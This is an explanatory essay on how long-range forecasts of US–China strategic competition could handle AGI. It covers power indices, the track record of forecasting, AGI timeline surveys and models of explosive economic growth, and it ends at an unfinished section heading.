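# How Long-Range Forecasts Can Handle Transformative Change in Strategic Competition

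## What long-range forecasts of power take for granted

A long-range forecast gives a probability or a range for something ten or more years away. Governments, banks and scholars make many such forecasts about strategic competition, the lasting rivalry between states or blocs over relative power. A typical one gives the chance that China's economy will be larger than America's in 2045, or a range for how many warships each navy will have by then. A state can get richer and better armed every year and still lose relative power if its rival grows faster, so the forecaster has to project at least two countries and compare them.

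Governments want long-range forecasts because some of their decisions have effects over similarly long periods. A submarine takes years to build and then serves for decades, and an alliance can outlive everyone who signed the treaty. Outside government, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs projected in a well-known 2003 paper that China's economy would pass that of the United States around 2040.

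Nearly all long-range forecasts of power make assumptions about growth, workers, inventions and resources that forecasters seldom state. These assumptions may no longer hold once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as humans. Some writers expect AGI to bring transformative change, meaning change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. If they are right, the balance of power in 2045 will depend largely on factors that the usual methods leave out.

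### Two American forecasting offices

Net assessment came out of the Cold War. In April 1972 Andrew Marshall, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, finished a report for the US Air Force called *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*. The government declassified it in 2010. According to a German translation of its summary, RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), Marshall's basic idea was that the United States was in a drawn-out arms race and should work out what the contest consisted of, clarify its own goals, and so become a strong competitor.

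Much American analysis at the time compared the two arsenals at a single date, or calculated what each side would have left after a nuclear exchange. Marshall instead wanted analysts to follow moves and countermoves over decades, and to think of the Soviet side as a set of organisations with budgets and habits. The standard example is the American bomber force. Soviet leaders, who had long borders to defend and remembered the German invasion of 1941, would spend heavily on air defence as long as the bombers existed, and that money could not go into something more dangerous. *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future* (Shishko, 1979) compared the Department of Defense with a firm that faces competitors and has to decide what to produce as well as how to produce it cheaply.

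Marshall brought the idea to the Pentagon, where he served as the first director of net assessment from 1973 to 2015. The Department of Defense (2026) describes the director's task as assessing the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American military capabilities and potential against those of other countries, to find threats or opportunities early. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described an office with about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, and credited it with anticipating China's military challenge several decades ahead.

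It is somewhat unclear whether the Office of Net Assessment still exists. On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that reassigned all its employees and cancelled its contracts, according to *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (Breaking Defense, 2025). *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (Yang, 2025) warned that the Pentagon would now focus on short-term priorities and be more likely to misjudge China. Hegseth then restored the office with a smaller budget, according to the encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment*, which relies on a Washington Post story of October 2025. But the Department of Defense register still lists the office as disestablished and names no director after March 2025. Since the Post's headline used the word "downgrades", it is probable that a smaller office survives and that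 its head no longer ranks among the secretary's principal advisers.

The Global Trends reports have fared worse. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the US intelligence agencies, produced them. QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* says the series began in 1997, with a new report every four or five years that looked fifteen to twenty years ahead. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the team within the council that wrote the reports. In ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, Gabbard's office accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda and said the draft 2025 edition violated professional standards of analysis. Former officials said the draft's material on climate change interfered with the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Straight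 Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Gabbard dropped the draft, so outsiders have no published text against which to check either explanation.

About 20 people had left the council or lost their posts there by July 2026, including senior officers responsible for analysis on Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026).

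### Two ways to put a number on power

Forecasting that one state will overtake another requires a measure of power, and the choice of measure matters more than one might expect.

The older of two common measures is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which the political scientist J. David Singer and colleagues built for a research project on the causes of war. For each country the index takes six shares of the world total and averages them:

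CINC = (share of total population + share of urban population + share of iron and steel production + share of primary energy consumption + share of military spending + share of military personnel) ÷ 6

Half the index consists of headcounts: total population, urban population and military personnel. Steel gets the same weight as the whole military budget.

Michael Beckley, another political scientist, proposed a simpler measure in 2018: gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) multiplied by GDP per head. Since GDP per head is GDP divided by population, the formula amounts to

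power = GDP² ÷ population

Beckley's measure divides by population, so of two countries with equal output, the one with fewer people scores higher. Beckley reasons that people have to eat and that a state must also police, house and care for them, so a large poor country has little left to use against a rival. For example, nineteenth-century China had an enormous economy but still lost wars to Britain.

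The two measures can give very different results. China ranked first on CINC in 2007, with 0.199 to the United States' 0.142. That year the American economy was about four times the size of China's at market exchange rates, and China had more than four times as many people, so Beckley's formula gives the United States a lead of roughly seventy to one (4 × 4 × 4.4). A forecast that "China will overtake the United States" had therefore already come true on CINC but was far from true on Beckley's measure.

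AI widens the gap between Beckley's measure and CINC. Suppose a country's output doubles because machines do much of the work, while its population stays the same. Its score on Beckley's measure quadruples. CINC's three headcounts stay the same however much work the machines do, so the country's CINC score rises only as far as it burns more energy, makes more steel or spends more on its forces.

Beckley's measure works better, but it misses some of the upkeep of AI systems. The denominator stands for the cost of keeping people alive and orderly. GDP already excludes the electricity that firms use in production, but it doesn't subtract the cost of equipment wearing out. If a country had to replace most of its chips every few years, a good part of its measured output would go to maintaining the computing capacity it already had.

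### An overtaking that never comes

The ordinary way to project a rivalry takes a few lines of arithmetic. Country A starts with an economy of 100 and grows 2% a year. Country B starts at 70 and grows 4%. The number of years until B draws level is

t = ln(100 ÷ 70) ÷ ln(1.04 ÷ 1.02) ≈ 18.4

where ln is the natural logarithm. The answer is already touchy. If B grows 3.5% instead of 4%, it needs 24 years, and at 3% it needs 37. Forecasters know this and usually give a range.

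Now let A, from year 10 onward, grow 10% a year, because AI has begun to do work that people used to do.

| Year | A at 2% throughout | B at 4% throughout | A at 10% from year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 104 | 122 |
| 18 | 143 | 142 | 261 |
| 20 | 149 | 153 | 316 |
| 30 | 181 | 227 | 820 |

B never overtakes A. In year 10 it is 85% of A's size and looks set to pass A within a decade, but by year 30 it is down to 28%. The usual kind of forecast range would not have covered this outcome, since a careful forecaster in year 0 might have let A's growth vary between 1% and 3%.

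The ten per cent growth rate is hypothetical, and whether AI could produce it is a question for growth economics. China averaged close to that rate for about three decades after 1978, but largely by adopting techniques that richer countries already had. No economy at the technological frontier has grown that fast for long.

Fast growth ruins the forecast when one side has it and the other does not. If B gets the same AI without delay and keeps its two-point edge, growing 12% from year 10, it overtakes A in year 19, almost on the original schedule. If B instead gets the technology five years late and then grows at 10% like A, it stays at 64% of A's size for as long as the two rates are equal.

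### The assumptions underneath

Five assumptions hold up the first version of that projection, and the second version breaks at least three of them.

Long-range forecasts of power assume that workers are people. The size of the workforce is the most reliable part of an ordinary forecast, because nearly everyone who will be working in eighteen years is already alive and demographers can count them. If AI systems can do the work, the size of the workforce depends on chips and electricity, and a country could double it in the time it takes to build the data centres.

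The projection assumes that growth rates change slowly. It gives each country a single rate for the whole period, which is reasonable if next year's rate will be close to this year's. The projection fails if the rate jumps, as in the table, and the error is larger under superexponential growth, where the percentage rate keeps rising.

A follower, here a state behind in AI, can grow faster than the leader partly because it can borrow what the leader has worked out. Technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventor to others through trade, copying, publication or theft, normally lets the follower narrow the gap. Export controls and secrecy can slow this process, and so can the leader's pace, if the leader has moved on by the time the follower finishes copying.

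The fourth assumption, the military version of the third, is that leads in weaponry erode. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and it did not use those years to subdue its rival. Forecasters therefore tend to treat a new weapon as a temporary advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the opposite case, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If AI could produce such a lead, which state is ahead in a single critical year might matter more than any trend.

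Last, long-range forecasts assume that usable resources are nearly fixed. There is only so much farmland and accessible oil, so when one state's share grows, others' must shrink. CINC has this assumption built in, since all six of its components are shares of a world total. But which resources are usable depends on technology. A state with very capable machines might reach minerals or energy sources that nobody can exploit today. Its rivals might then care less about their share of the old total, or fight harder over the new one.

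### Vinge's claim and three things to forecast

A forecaster can respond to each of those failures, at least by replacing a bad assumption with a better one. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made a more drastic claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 essay for a NASA symposium.

Vinge wrote about superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The route to it that Vinge took most seriously goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which would design better ones in turn. Good called this rapid progress, driven by AI improving AI, an "intelligence explosion." Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point beyond which people's models of the future stop working. The essay compares this to the rise of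 humans among the animals. People can test ideas in their heads instead of waiting for natural selection, and an observer could not have foreseen cities from the earlier history of life. People would be similarly unable to foresee what minds that run such tests far faster would do.

Vinge expected the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also claimed that prediction fails once such intelligence exists. Either claim could be true without the other. The second is the one that threatens long-range forecasting, though critics reply that physical limits and incentives would constrain even very intelligent agents.

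How much Vinge's argument threatens a forecast depends on the period the forecast covers. Before the transition to superintelligence, human institutions still make the decisions, and the argument hardly affects the fairly ordinary questions forecasters face, such as which state has more chips and power stations, which has the better laboratories, and how far behind the follower is. During the transition, events may move very fast, but the starting positions are known and people still have much of the control, so a forecaster can at least ask how long the transition will last and whether a losing state would attack. The argument matters most for the period after the transition, when minds that no forecaster can imitate may make the important choices, and the United States and China may no longer be the entities that compete.

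A forecast that gives only a calendar date mixes all of these together. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that the transition comes before 2045, and gives B an 80% chance of being ahead of A in that year if it does not come and a 30% chance if it does. The overall figure is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30%, or 50%. Of those 50 points, 32 come from the ordinary projection, which applies only if nothing transformative happens, and 18 come from a guess about a world where that projection is no guide. Someone who reads only the 50% will take it to mean a close race between two economies.

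## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

A track record could support or undermine a figure like the 80% in that example, B's chance of being ahead if nothing transformative happens. Weather forecasters have a track record because they find out the next day whether it rained. Someone who gives a probability for 2045 has to wait until 2045 to find out what happened, and few forecasters in earlier decades wrote down probabilities that anyone can now check.

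### Bombs and borders, 1988 to 2022

The best evidence comes from a small side project by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock spent much of the 1980s and 1990s collecting experts' predictions about politics, most of them for the next one to five years, but also asked some people in 1988 and 1997 to make forecasts 25 years ahead. The last of those forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

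Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether countries would lose territory to secessionists and whether their borders with neighbours would change. Four people in the 1988 group and eleven in the 1997 group specialised in nuclear proliferation, and nine in the 1997 group specialised in borders and secession.

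The researchers chose nuclear status and borders because both change slowly but do change. A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, which together are called the reference class. For proliferation, the reference class was 21 candidates in each year that might plausibly want a bomb. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea did in 2006, giving a base rate of 12% over 25 years. The choice of countries mattered a lot, because including unlikely candidates such as Iceland and Fiji would have made the rate much lower and made all the forecasters look very accurate. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases, or 23%.

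Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(f − x)²

where f is the probability given and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Proliferation: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
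| Proliferation: always use the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Proliferation: always predict no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always use the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: always predict no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The base-rate rows use frequencies that nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997, so they are harder to beat than they look. Forecasters still beat them at 10 and 25 years on both subjects.

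The proliferation specialists did better than the other forecasters. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not, while the others gave 52% and 13%. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon nine years later.

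Specialists in borders had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has an equally solid theory of why countries break up. If that's right, forecasts about AI and national power probably involve both kinds of question. The number of chips a country can make in ten years is partly an engineering question, but whether its government will hold together while machines take over most office work is much more like the questions about borders.

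The study has major weaknesses, which the researchers acknowledge. The samples were very small. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers picked questions that gave forecasters a fair chance, and the period turned out to be calm. The results refute the view that forecasting 25 years ahead is always hopeless, but they provide little evidence of how often it works.

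### When the risk itself changes

Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether each person's answers for 5, 10 and 25 years fitted together. If an event has probability f in every period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

Here 1 − f is the chance that the event doesn't happen in one period, and (1 − f)ᵀ is the chance that it doesn't happen in any of the T periods. A steady risk of 1% a year comes to 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, over 25 years. Over a century it comes to 63%, whereas adding the yearly risks would give 100%.

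The forecasters' answers fitted this formula better than they fitted simple addition, and the proliferation specialists came closest. The usual mistake was to raise the probability too little for longer periods. Under the formula, someone who gives 20% for the next five years should give 36% for ten and 67% for twenty-five, but most people whose five-year answer was 10% or more gave longer-range answers that were too low.

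All of this supposes that the risk stays the same. Suppose instead that it is 1% a year for ten years and then rises to 5%. The chance over 25 years becomes

1 − (0.99¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁵) ≈ 58%

A forecaster who knew the annual risk exactly in year 0, and who made no mistake with the formula, would still have said 22%.

Tetlock and colleagues worry that this sort of change would reduce their best forecasters' accuracy the most, because those forecasters' answers were closest to the steady-risk formula. That isn't clear for borders, where forecasters who departed from the formula mostly gave lower probabilities, so a surge in risk would have reduced their accuracy even more.

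The worry is much clearer with nuclear war, which the 1997 group also forecast. Proliferation specialists gave it a 5% chance within ten years, and the others gave it 13%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

The specialists' skill also came from specific knowledge, such as which governments had weapons programmes, which felt threatened and which would give way under sanctions. AI could make some of that knowledge obsolete. If it made enriching uranium much easier, more countries could plausibly become nuclear powers, and specialists who relied on their old sense of which countries lacked the means would make errors.

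### Old forecasts are hard to score

More than one study would help. Old forecasts are plentiful, but Luke Muehlhauser reviewed collections of them for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it is difficult to learn much of value from them.

Some long-range forecasts are easy to check. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the real number was about 6.1 billion. But many old forecasts are too vague to judge, and others are precise but concern figures that governments keep secret or no longer collect. Forecasters often had little reason to be accurate, and they rarely attached probabilities, so a reader can't tell a hunch from a near-certainty. Most forecasts also lack a baseline like the "no change" rows in the table above, so even a high hit rate may only mean that the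 questions were easy.

This last problem affects the most encouraging result about weapons forecasts. Alexander Kott explained in War on the Rocks that military planners need long forecasts because a major programme commonly takes about two decades from concept to first deployment, and the basic science can take ten years before that. After the Soviet Union collapsed, several writers described the military technology they expected by 2020, including unmanned systems, guns, missiles and electronic warfare. Kott and Perconti (2018) scored these predictions in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* and found their accuracy "quite high", though it differed a lot between information technologies and other technologies. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on what counts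 as accurate.

The 76% score is hard to judge without knowing what a simple baseline forecast would have scored. Slow procurement probably also made forecasting easier. If a weapon takes twenty or thirty years to develop, a well-informed writer in 1995 could find much of the 2020 arsenal already in laboratories and budget requests. AI that sped up weapons research would remove some of that advantage.

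Less specialised forecasts have done worse. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the predictions good and timely. The share varied widely between fields.

Fye and colleagues (2013) compared technology forecasts on nine attributes and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts made with quantitative methods were more accurate overall and were the most accurate about when something would happen. Expert forecasts were the most accurate about whether it would happen at all. Long-range forecasts did worse than a random guess, which is hard to reconcile with Kott and Perconti's figure of 76%. Part of the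 gap may come from how strictly each team treated dates, since a forecast with the right weapon but the wrong decade can count as a hit or a miss.

In strategic competition, the date of a change matters a great deal. A forecast that both countries will eventually have very capable AI could be accurate and still be almost useless to a defence ministry, because it gives no date.

### The record on AI

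Forecasts of AI progress have a much shorter record, and most of the errors are in the same direction. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists in threats to humanity with superforecasters, people whose earlier predictions about world events had been unusually accurate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups debated for four months and neither changed the other's views much. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run.

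The tournament also included near-term questions about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems. On three of these questions, superforecasters gave chances of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that occurred. The same advances in language models raised all three scores, so it is fairer to count these forecasts as one large mistake about the pace of progress than to treat the results as independent, which would put the probability of all three at about 1 in 740.

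People who follow AI closely have done better, at least over a single year. The AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers, asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
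| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were accurate, except the one for Cybench. Forecasts of real-world outcomes were much less accurate, some too high and others too low. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, partly because the organisers had supplied an out-of-date starting figure. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

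An older analysis for Open Philanthropy found another pattern in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Analysts therefore can't correct such forecasts just by assuming that revenue and investment lag behind benchmark scores. This matters for forecasts of national power because revenue and investment are better measures of a country's strength than a score on a mathematics test.

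The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts had also expected too little, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and the actual score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July.

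The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

Todd chose and graded the forecasts, including some of Todd's own, so this exercise is less formal than Tetlock's. Todd also found that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. One of the more accurate forecasts Todd found was AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Events so far have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group reported that OpenAI's revenue had run slightly ahead of the scenario, while the company's valuation and the speed-up of AI research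 by AI had fallen behind.

### Dates for AGI

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but repeated surveys show how they change. In 2012 and 2013, researchers surveyed four groups of experts, whose median answer gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That date is within the range from the 2012 and 2013 surveys, but 13 years earlier than the forecast from a similar survey in 2022.

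A journal published those results in 2025, and people still cite them as current expert opinion, though they are now better read as a record of past opinion. They also show how much the wording of a question affects the answers. The researchers gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, but that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. If machines can already beat people at every task, it is hard to see which occupation would take another 69 years to become automatable.

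A more recent panel gave slightly later dates for a somewhat different milestone. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a poll of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

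The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only within the 80%, so their overall chance by that year is roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. They also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, which is 60% overall. On a straight line between these two points, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

Others expect something much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project wrote in November that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, the earliest forecast among them gave even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

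The definitions explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050, since AI research is one occupation and the panel's standard covers nearly all office work. Most of the rest probably comes from disagreement about how quickly automated research would lead to the automation of other work. A government planning submarines can't just plan for a date in between, because it would need a different fleet for each date.

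### Does a good short-range record carry over?

Many people would judge long-range forecasters by their recent accuracy, which would have worked reasonably well for proliferation. Specialists were more accurate than non-specialists at five years, and their accuracy declined more slowly after that.

Short-range accuracy is less useful for judging long-range forecasts about AI. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later, and found that their forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who agree on next year's test scores can still disagree by decades about when those scores will lead to human-level machines.

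A more basic difficulty is that early scores can't distinguish between forecasters who disagree only about later years. Suppose one forecaster believes a risk will stay at 1% a year and another believes it will rise to 5% after year 10. Under the compounding formula, both give a 9.6% chance of the event in the first ten years, so they will earn identical scores for that decade, however many people check. Yet their forecasts for the chance of the event by year 25 are 22% and 58%. To choose between them, one has to look at their reasons for expecting the rise or doubting it.

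A bad short-range record is more informative. The panel that gave 2050 for AGI also forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Forecasters who expect too little progress over eight months have some reason to make their later dates earlier too, though 2050 could still be right, since the panel may expect obstacles that have little to do with software.

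AI systems could in principle do some of this work. They can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, apply the compounding formula without mistakes, and average many attempts at the same question. In Tetlock's data, averaging people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, apparently because much of the disagreement at that range was noise. But copies of one model have the same training, so averaging their forecasts would not remove the errors they share.

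Researchers have tested AI forecasters almost entirely on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Questions that have already resolved are a poor substitute, because a model that has read about India's 1998 nuclear tests cannot forecast them. A developer could avoid this problem by training a model only on text from before 1988 and then giving it Tetlock's questions. A good score would be evidence of long-range skill, but only for a period when growth rates changed slowly and people, rather than AI, did the work.

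## Economic growth when machines can do the work

Forecasters' track records come entirely from economies that relied on people for labour. A firm that doubles its profits can order twice as many machines the same year, but it can't increase the supply of people in the same way. This limit explains much of why growth rates have changed slowly. AGI could remove it for office work, and AGI with good robots could remove it for nearly all work.

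### How output could buy labour

Economists divide the inputs to production into labour and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment). Today the two are complements, so a second lorry is of little use to a firm with one driver. Extra capital therefore helps less and less, and lasting growth has to come from inventions that make each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the pace of such improvement in developed countries at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

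Suppose that machines can do everything a worker does, including building more machines. If all output comes from machines, then

growth rate = s × A − d

where s is the share of output that people invest, A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year, and d is the share of machines that wears out. Say that people invest 20% of output and that 5% of machines wear out each year. If a machine can build half of another machine in a year, the economy grows 5%. If it can build one, the economy grows 15%, and if it can build two, 35%.

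Growth is fast but steady as long as A stays the same, and becomes superexponential when A rises. A probably would rise, because some of the machines would work in laboratories, finding ways for each machine to produce more. The rest would work in factories and raise output directly. Both kinds of work would leave more output to spend on machine labour the following year, so the growth rate would climb from 5% towards 15% and 35%.

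In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2021) explained that for most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke down in the leading economies from about 1880, when people began having fewer children as they got richer, and growth there settled near 2% a year per head. A machine workforce would restore the loop because its growth would not depend on births. Davidson concluded that explosive growth, meaning world output rising more than 30% a year, was plausible this century but far from certain.

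Land and minerals don't multiply when machines do. With a fixed supply of land and a population that doesn't grow, Trammell and Korinek's model gives

growth rate = rate of technological progress ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

Capital receives about a third of income today. If machines replaced workers and landowners kept 5% of income, capital would receive the other 95%. Technological progress of 1% a year would then produce annual growth of 20% instead of 1.5%. In this model, land stops the growth rate from rising indefinitely, but growth of 20% a year would still multiply output about sixfold in a decade.

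Automating research without automating production has a less certain effect. Trammell and Korinek find that it could speed up growth if many machines can usefully work on the same problems at once, or leave the growth rate bounded if they can't. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about growth. In their simulation, complete automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. In growth economics, "singularity" means that a quantity in the model becomes infinite at a finite date, which differs from Vinge's claim about prediction. Progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

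Shortages could still interrupt the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the possibility that AI research continues to need human labour, computing power or data that AI can't supply. Higher output might pay for more computing power and data, but it can't quickly increase the number of workers.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size for ever. Davidson argued in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that superexponential growth would change this, and that a country could become dominant without attacking anyone. The argument uses the equation

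Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. At every moment a country's growth rate equals k times its output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. Take k = 0.02, a value chosen only for illustration, and let the two countries start at 1 and 0.5.

| Year | Larger country: output | Larger country: growth rate | Smaller country: output | Smaller country: growth rate | Ratio |
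|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2% | 0.50 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 25 | 2.00 | 4% | 0.67 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 10.00 | 20% | 0.91 | 1.8% | 11 |
| 49 | 50.00 | 100% | 0.98 | 2.0% | 51 |

Most of the divergence comes in the last five years, so for the first 25 a forecaster could easily take this for an ordinary rivalry in which one side does somewhat better.

The equation cannot hold all the way to year 50, when the denominator for the larger country reaches zero and its output becomes infinite. A real country would run short of energy and materials before then, or of ways to get rid of waste heat, and even a very good robot needs some minimum time to build another one.

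A ceiling on output would also let the smaller country catch up. Suppose neither country can produce more than 100. The larger one reaches that limit after 49.5 years, when its output is about a hundred times the other's. The smaller one reaches it after 99.5 years, and the two are then equal. Davidson accepts that such a lead could be temporary unless the leader used it to claim resources in space. Even a temporary lead would matter, though, because the smaller country would need fifty years to close the gap.

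The equation has a problem well before its limit, because it assumes that each country grows only from its own output. Large economies don't generally grow faster than small ones today, partly because goods and ideas cross borders. Davidson says that if countries trade freely, the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow without trade while all other countries traded with each other, they would have three quarters of world output and, by the equation, would initially grow three times as fast.

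A country or bloc that wants to outgrow the rest therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. It could then stop trading and still be the larger unit, and the others would know this when they bargained over the terms of trade. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Davidson puts the American equivalent at about 70%. The comparison works if American output, a quarter of the world's, rises eightfold relative to everyone else's rather than as a share of the total. This gives 2 ÷ (2 + 0.75), or 73%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and China might reach that share if AI requires an enormous industrial build-out.

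The next objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Chipmaking, for example, depends on firms in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, whose machines American firms would have to reinvent. Davidson replies that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output by two-thirds, leaving the leader's share unchanged. With output doubling every year, the leader would make up the loss in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a deal that preserved its advantage.

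This reply works only if both sides lose about equally. Suppose a leader with 60% of world output loses two thirds of its output while the rest of the world loses one third. The leader's share drops to 43%, and the rest of the world now produces more than it does. The leader would have to replace its most important imports before the break, which would take years and be fairly visible to its rivals.

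Davidson also considers whether a bloc would hold together. If 51 equal partners can leave 49 others behind, 26 of them could later do the same to the remaining 25, and all 51 can foresee this. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop a region from breaking away. Forethought considers copying by followers a more serious obstacle than any of these, and the strength of the argument depends on how well a leader could prevent it.

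Limits on land could also stop the larger country from pulling further ahead because of its size. If growth settles at a steady 20% in both countries, as in Trammell and Korinek's model with land, the larger country keeps whatever advantage it had when growth settled.

### Tasks that resist automation

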